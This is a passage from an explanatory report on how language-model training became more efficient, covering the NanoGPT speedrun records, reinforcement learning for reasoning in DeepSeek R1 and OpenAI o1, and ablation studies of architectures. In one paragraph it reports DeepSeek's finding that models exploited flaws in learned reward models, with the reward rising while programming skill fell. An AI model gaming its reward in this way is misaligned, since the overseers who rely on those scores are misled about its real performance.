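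A separate optimizer track avoids much of this difficulty. It counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings, but not the network. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports on 153 attempts by AI agents on this track. The best reached the target in 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. In earlier tests, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

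### Most of the saving came from fewer operations

In May 2026 Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many FLOPs each record run used, and found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOPs. Better software, lower precision and similar changes had sped up training only about 1.1-fold since the contest began.

The contest's own figures from early 2025 fit this estimate. Training had become 15 times faster, while the number of tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If the arithmetic per token stayed about the same, all changes other than the cut in tokens made training only 1.1 times faster.

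However, 1.1 is a net figure, and larger gains and losses may have partly cancelled out. In 2024, a PyTorch upgrade cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and 16-bit activations later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. Together these two changes made training 1.15 times faster without reducing the FLOPs. Other changes probably made the processors less efficient, for example by adding small operations that left them waiting for data from memory. Karpathy's baseline also already used well-optimized software, which left less room for improvement.

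Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency rose about 1.6-fold per year. This estimate spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, rather than the two years of the contest. The longer period makes sense for measuring how fast researchers discover better methods, since many early contestants were applying discoveries from before 2024. The 31-fold speedup over the 22 months to March 2026 works out at more than sixfold per year, but this mostly measures how quickly motivated people can improve an outdated baseline.

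The slower rate is close to the 1.58-fold per year that Gundlach and colleagues' earlier experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. But for 2019 to 2023, which both sources cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the contest's yearly rate gives 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's gains don't carry over to larger models, and that the experiments left out some innovations.

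These rates exclude gains from better data because the contest keeps the text fixed. Gundlach roughly estimates that better text, and better use of it, would multiply the total gain since GPT-2 by another factor of ten and raise the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold.

Gundlach also found that most records were small improvements, and Brunborg's list shows the same pattern. Of the 74 records between January 2025 and the 67.6-second record in 2026, only three cut the time by more than 5%, and about half cut it by 1% or less. The next two records were larger improvements.

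### The jump from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds

The first of them cut the time by 41% with several changes at once. One was to use a sampled softmax early in training, so the output layer scored only the correct token and some of the others instead of the whole vocabulary.

This shortcut saves much more in a small model than in a large one. In the smallest GPT-2, the output layer has 38.6 million weights, nearly a third of the total. In Llama 3 405B, it has only about 0.5% of the weights, so the shortcut would save almost nothing.

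The record also used a table with 84.6 million rows for n-grams (sequences of n tokens), which works like the earlier table for pairs. Even with only two numbers per row, the table would hold more than 124 million numbers. The rules allow this because the 124-million limit applies only to active parameters, and the network reads only a few rows per token.

Other changes included 8-bit arithmetic throughout the feed-forward layers, an optimizer called ANVIL, fewer layers and a different shape for the attention step. The program also recorded a whole training step as one sequence of instructions, which the processors could replay without waiting for the CPU. We can't tell from the total how much each change saved. Several changes altered the network, so the 1.7-fold speedup does not measure the training method alone.

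### Brunborg's n-gram hints

On 28 October 2026 Brunborg announced a world record of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9 seconds. This sixfold improvement was larger than the 5.4-fold improvement from all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

Language models learn little from text they see only a few times, yet quotations, facts and stock phrases often recur at long intervals. Brunborg therefore used the computer's CPUs, which earlier entries had left mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens), the table lists the tokens that followed it. As the network processes a passage, the program looks up the most recent tokens and gives the network the most common continuations as hints. During training, the network learns how much weight to give them.

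Long matches are rare but reliable. If the training text contains *The Merchant of Venice*, the words "If you prick us, do we not" will lead to the hint "bleed". Matching only the word "not" gives much less useful hints, because so many words can follow it.

Brunborg found passages from that play, from *Moby-Dick* and from a NASA explainer in the test text. Each occurs only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, so the network itself probably never trained on them. Without hints, a model had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of 1–3%. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, corresponding to a probability of 83–97%. These are extreme cases, and most of the overall gain came from common short phrases and ordinary text.

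Hints shorten training because they leave the network less to learn. Suppose that 10% of the test tokens have reliable hints and an average loss of 0.1. To reach 3.28 overall, the network then needs an average loss of only (3.28 − 0.01)/0.9, or 3.63, on the remaining 90%. If those tokens are about as difficult as the rest, the network can stop training much earlier. (The 10% is only an illustration.)

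### Whether hints count as better training

The contest's page defines success as producing any probability model that predicts the first 10,485,760 test tokens well enough, so a network with a lookup table can qualify. Its predictions are genuine as long as the table's hints come only from the training text and the preceding tokens. The network has to learn when to use those hints.

But the finished model now includes the table as well as a trained transformer. Without the table, the transformer's weights would not reach a loss of 3.28 after so little training. Anyone using the model has to keep the table in memory and search it for each new token. Building the table also takes work that a FLOP count would mostly leave out, because counting and looking up tokens requires hardly any floating-point arithmetic.

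The table also gives the model information from far more text, though the source of the text is the same. It draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the early-2025 record used for training and nearly four times as many as Karpathy's baseline.

A fairer test of training efficiency would give the old and new methods the same table. If the network from the 39.9-second record also learned to use hints, it would probably reach a loss well below 3.28. The sixfold speedup therefore shows the value of adding a table to a briefly trained network, not a compute-equivalent gain for training the network itself.

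Hints might help a large model less, because it trains on trillions of tokens and memorizes many common phrases, though they could still help with rare text. Better recall of repeated passages also might not make a model better at mathematics or programming, so the loss could fall without the usual benefits.

### Do the gains carry over to large models?

A common objection to the contest is that methods that work on a tiny model may fail on a large one. The three-minute record used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (by the estimate C ≈ 6ND), roughly a millionth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher. Its model was also trained on only about six tokens per parameter, less than a third of the Chinchilla ratio, which large developers now far exceed. A method that speeds up only the earliest part of training could therefore win the contest and be useless to a large developer.

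Some of the contest's tricks, such as the list of 64 weights that suited eight processors, clearly depend on its particular set-up. Gundlach distinguishes these tricks, which may work at only one scale, from methods whose benefit steadily grows or shrinks with size. Jordan agrees that some methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. One example is logit softcapping, which keeps the output scores within fixed limits. Tightening those limits saved 10 seconds in January 2025.

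In reply to the objection, the contest's page describes a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 network and matched GPT-2's largest version on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. By then, the small model trained 3.4 to 3.75 times faster than its own baseline. Most of the gain therefore seems to have carried over to a model 12 times larger, although the two comparisons use different measures.

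Gundlach also compared training curves and found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger in the smaller model. In the 350-million-parameter track, most of the progress came from a single entry that scaled up methods from the main contest. These results make it unlikely that the speedups are specific to the smallest model, but 1.5 billion parameters is still far below the size of leading models.

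Muon is the best evidence that a method from the contest can work at much larger scales. Developers used it for Kimi K2 and, as METR notes, for GLM-4.5. An estimate on the contest's page was that Muon made training about 1.5 times as data-efficient. Most later tests support a range with that figure at the top, so the contest's results correctly showed that Muon was useful, but the estimate may have been too high.

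Contestants can also miss methods whose benefit grows strongly with compute, because they might see no gain in a model with 124 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in this way. Gundlach finds no clear case of such a method among the speedrun records.

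## 2024–2026: reinforcement learning on existing language models

The gains so far come mostly from pretraining. In 2024 and 2025, developers found that a short extra stage of training could greatly improve the reasoning of pretrained transformers. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the program reinforces the correct attempts. At the Chinese developer DeepSeek, this stage took less than 4% as many chip-hours as training DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The extra stage raised the base model's score on a hard mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%.

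### What developers expected

Before September 2024, developers usually got better reasoning by pretraining a larger model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. In post-training, a model typically learned to imitate example answers, then learned from the scores of a second network that predicted how much people would like its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

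DeepSeek tried two ideas for training reasoning directly that had seemed promising, but adopted neither. The first was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Feedback on each step seemed likely to help because a single judgment on an answer of several thousand tokens doesn't show where the answer went wrong. The second was tree search, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The search would explore many continuations of a partial answer, guided by a network that estimated which were worth pursuing.

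### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a long chain of thought in which it works through the problem, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics for strong school students | 9.3% | 74.4% |
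| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o scored 12% on AIME, according to the text of the announcement. The gains were largest on problems that take many steps. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early version of o1, on some ordinary writing tasks.

OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not describe the training method. *o1 a technical primer* argued from hints that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and had learned to search within its own chain of thought, for example by dropping one approach and trying another. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a method this simple could work.

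### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released two reasoning models in January 2025. It trained the first, R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared each final answer with the correct one or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

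The update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others to the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, answer i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only the first is correct. The rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and the others get −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (The format reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out.)

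The program then changes the weights to increase the group's average of

min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D_KL

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, so it starts at 1. The update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

The clip function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With ε = 0.2, if the right answer has become 1.5 times as probable, the formula uses 1.2 instead of 1.5, so the answer contributes 2.08 instead of 2.60. Making it even more probable adds nothing more. When training its second model, R1, DeepSeek loosened the limit to ε = 10 because a tight one removed the learning signal from many tokens. The last term is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek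 replaced every 400 steps.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a correct answer. But useful reasoning steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so over many answers they become more likely. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

### An algorithm from the year before

DeepSeek had already introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). The standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The prediction is especially hard for long answers, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves the memory the second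 network would need.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO was that it needed less memory, compute and tuning. It did not clearly learn better than a well-tuned PPO. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close after the researchers tuned one constant.

Early results gave little sign of the substantial gains that followed. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH test, a useful but ordinary gain. When DeepSeek later tried to train reasoning in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, so a researcher with only small models could reasonably have given up on the method.

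### Results and discarded alternatives

R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME is its average score with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. (Some early accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for a single answer. The higher figure comes from DeepSeek's revised paper.)

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and length jumped, so part of the late rise in "wait" may reflect longer answers.

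R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning, with some rewards for helpfulness. Both models and the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-V3 share the same pretrained base, so their scores differ only because of post-training and the length of their answers:

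| | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general helpfulness | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 far more useful as an assistant, but they hardly changed its AIME score and lowered its GPQA score. Training on the readable examples initially cut the AIME score to 59.0%, but more reinforcement learning restored it. Gains on fixing real software bugs were small. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks because they take a long time to check.

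Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, or about $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The total for R1 was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. These figures exclude the base model and the experiments on smaller models.

DeepSeek's researchers also reported that process reward models had not worked well. It was hard to define a single step of general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and the model could easily exploit flaws in a learned reward model. Because of this exploitation, they avoided neural reward models for reasoning altogether. In one run with a learned helpfulness score, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

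Tree search failed because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting the search left the model stuck on poor solutions, and the researchers could not train a network that judged partial answers well enough. They caution that their failures don't prove these methods can't work.

### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer, so a higher score could come from better training, the extra compute or both. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

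Generating more tokens did not bring GPT-4o up to R1's level. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each contest problem, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than R1 but hardly improved. On AIME, 64 answers per problem raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 can find and correct a mistake within a single answer, while separate attempts can't build on one another. Training seems to have taught R1 to make good use of a long answer, but GPT-4o has a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

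Some gains come from using more compute when the model answers rather than from more efficient training. With the same weights, o1 scored 74% on AIME with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, made the distinction harder to draw. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had reached 5%. François Chollet, who created the test, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). o3 scored 87.5% when given 172 times the compute.

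Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that o1 and o3 were never run on this test at the same cost. The cheaper version of o3 used more than 10 times as much compute per puzzle as the cheapest o1, and the expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public puzzles. The change from o1-preview to o1 is better evidence of improved training, because the cost of reaching a given score fell to about a third.

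### How large the gain was

Lorica reports that o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o 127, despite a similar pretraining loss. These scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo 127.6 in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Leading models later improved by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at that rate.

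Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI combined it with fine-tuning on high-quality data, and o3 also writes longer answers.

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate based on limited data. The estimate varies by benchmark and excludes the experiments needed to develop the method.

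The gain required little additional compute relative to the total, partly because post-training had used so little before. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. But Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pretraining compute after eight months, and further increases would add much more to the total.

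Longer answers also offset some of the training saving. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If reasoning training saved DeepSeek from pretraining with ten times as much, it avoided about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. An extra 8,000 tokens per answer costs a model of this size about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so the longer answers would use up the saving after about 50 billion hard questions. (The break-even point would be higher still if the alternative were a larger model, which would cost more per token to run.)

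Progress continued after the first reasoning models. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. For a given base-model perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved, which was 13.3 points a year.

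The 52% excludes the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models already had reasoning training. It includes everything that improved scores without lowering perplexity, such as better fine-tuning data and longer answers. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text, but it may not apply to closed models. Pretraining also still matters. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's published loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

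### New ability or existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities from pretraining more reliably. If it only improves reliability, its gains should eventually run out unless pretraining improves. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

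GRPO gives some reason to expect this. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their accuracy. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right, but at 0.1% the chance is under 2%. The base model therefore needs some initial success. But practice on easier problems could raise its success rate on harder ones until it can learn from those too.

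The best-known evidence that base models already have these abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many.

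Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful even while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it will solve about 99% of them at least once. If training raises its success rate to 80% on four-fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest, its score with one attempt rises from 2% to 64%, while its score with 256 attempts falls to 80%.

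A model can sometimes pass this test by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so they must have strengthened habits the model already had. But they did little for models from other families, so the result may reflect Qwen's pretraining more than reinforcement learning in general.

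DeepSeek's results leave it unclear how much the model's reasoning depended on examples in its pretraining text. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out imitation of o1, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Examples of o1's reasoning were therefore probably unnecessary, but the model could still have learned from other reasoning in its training text.

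The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from longer training. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did no better when both were allowed many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so it was not an ordinary pretrained model.

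These experiments suggest that short training runs mostly make existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs can add abilities on tasks the model had little training on. The distinction matters less for compute efficiency at first, because a user who can't check 256 answers benefits when the first answer is right.

### Making the method cheaper

Training can save compute by avoiding questions that provide no learning signal. As R1-Zero improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more and more questions, and those groups have zero advantages. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced such questions with others on which the model got some answers right and some wrong. It also raised the upper clipping limit and changed the weight of long answers in the update. With these changes, Qwen2.5-32B reached 50% on AIME in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had needed to reach 47% with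 the same base model. The saving in compute was probably smaller, because the model had to write extra answers to find useful questions.

Distillation saves more if a strong reasoning model already exists. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with the help of its larger models, and the result scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, it scored only 47.0%. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger models.

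Ordinary distillation has a weakness: the student learns from the teacher's text, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. A common penalty is

ln(p_student/p_teacher)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher only 0.03, the penalty is ln 20, or 3.0. If they agree, it is zero. The student gets feedback on thousands of tokens per answer, whereas reinforcement learning provides one verdict on the whole answer.

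Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through ordinary distillation:

| | AIME 2024 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the chip-hours, though again the figures exclude the teacher's training. The method takes little compute to copy reasoning ability into a smaller model, but a developer first needs a teacher that has that ability. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

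## 2025–2026: experiments on where the gains came from

Published models differ in many ways at once, so statistical estimates of progress can't show which changes mattered. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained small models with old and new methods and compared the results. These experiments suggest that most of the progress in pretraining came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer and from using better text. With the transformer and the data unchanged, better training methods probably made pretraining only two to six times as efficient.

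### Undoing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. Then they compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

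| Newer method | Older method | Gain | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each step in a layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 | Architecture |
| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 | Training |
| Rotary embeddings | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 | Architecture |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 | Architecture |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 | Architecture |
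| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two earlier schedules | under 1.05 | Training |

(Normalization rescales the vectors inside the network to keep their size steady.)

No single change doubled training efficiency. The gains were also smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in other researchers' later tests.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. An old component can do worse in a modern network than in the network it came from, so swapping in one old component at a time exaggerates the value of its replacement.

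But the size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the team compared individual training curves instead, the gain was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

For changes that are hard to test in tiny models, they relied on published results. They estimated that mixture-of-experts models gave at most a twofold gain. They also found an estimate that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, but left it out of their total because it was too uncertain. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and those they took from published results for less than another tenfold, so the total at small scales was under 100-fold.

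### Two gains that grow with compute

The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM accounts for most of the remaining gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured this advantage with transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. If the fitted curves hold at larger scales, the advantage would be 77-fold at the compute used for large training runs in 2017 and 352-fold at the compute used for those in 2023.

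The other gain that depends on scale came from replacing OpenAI's rule for dividing compute with the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula, rather than measuring it, that this gain was 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

The two gains multiply to about 1,300. Mixture-of-experts models and the other changes since 2017 contribute another factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the team calculates each change's share on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

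Other versions of the paper give different figures, partly because they cover different periods:

| Version | Compute level | Total gain | Two scale-dependent changes | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 2025, about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs | 21,400 | 846 × nearly 10 | 91% |
| Earlier version | 2023 | 6,930 | 2,700 | 89% |
| Latest version | 2023 | 3,360 | 352 × 3.7 | 88% |

The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives 6,930. The main conclusion held after the revision, but the total for 2023 fell by half, which suggests that the total is only a rough estimate.

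The latest total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the gap. The gap may also not be real, because the larger figure is an extrapolation and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI notes Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

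### Progress without new discoveries

The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM is 4.6 times as large at the 2023 compute level as at the 2017 level. The advantage would grow this much even if nobody improved the transformer, and the increase would disappear if the baseline were the 2017 transformer instead of the LSTM.

The choice of baseline therefore depends on the question. The LSTM is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much the transformer has improved training efficiency in total, but a poor one for predicting how much less compute training will need if compute stops growing, because much of the measured gain would stop too.

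Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with the earlier version's figures. With compute growing as it did historically, the gain is 21,400-fold, and the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the gain is 155-fold and the halving time is about 13 months. These halving times also depend on the dates chosen. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, whereas Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives a halving time of about 18 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then at that scale has been much slower than either halving time suggests.

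*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) concludes that the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artifact of their method. A reader objected that their data include models trained with similar compute in different years, so the method should have found no progress if the later models were no better. The objection is right in principle, but compute and time are so closely correlated in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

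### How far the small runs can be trusted

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, but the conclusions concern models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in a curve's slope into a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value. The estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Changing the assumed loss floor affected the estimate much less.

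The same problem affects changes that seem not to depend on scale. The fitted exponents are 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, and the team treats them as practically equal. If the difference is real, the modern version's advantage grows by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute and roughly doubles between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOPs.

Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Earlier studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues also disagree. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between transformers and models that combined the two designs.

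Estimates for mixture-of-experts models vary even more. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. If either is right, the twofold estimate is much too low, and architecture accounts for an even larger share of the gains.

Gundlach and colleagues probably overestimate the Chinchilla gain, because they used DeepMind's original constants, including the rounded ones, which Besiroglu and colleagues had shown to be wrong. Correcting the constants lowers the gain from 3.7 to about 2.4 at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and from 9.4 to 4.8 at 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The total gain hardly changes, because the transformers in the experiments already used a sensible split between model size and training data, but more of it is due to the architecture and less to the training method.

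The calculation also assumes that developers followed OpenAI's rule, but they followed it only loosely. For GPT-3's compute, the rule recommends about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a better split between parameters and tokens could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute, a gain of only 1.6-fold.

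### Which innovations need a lot of compute

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to powerful chips. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts models a 7- to 11-fold gain, and classed both as compute-dependent.

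They then tested five smaller innovations in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
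| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention reuses some intermediate results of the attention calculation to save memory, and sparse attention links each token to only some of the earlier ones. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the table supports their classification, because the first group of methods helped at both sizes and the second group did better in the larger model. But the combined gain of the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Every run also lasted 50,000 steps, so the larger model trained on less text per parameter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of shorter training.

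Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline. The study defines gain so that a method that matches the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps scores at least 1, yet the reported gain for sparse attention is 0.96. The figure for multi-query attention has the same problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how these methods scale, though it confirms that some methods help even in small models.

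### Better text against better recipes

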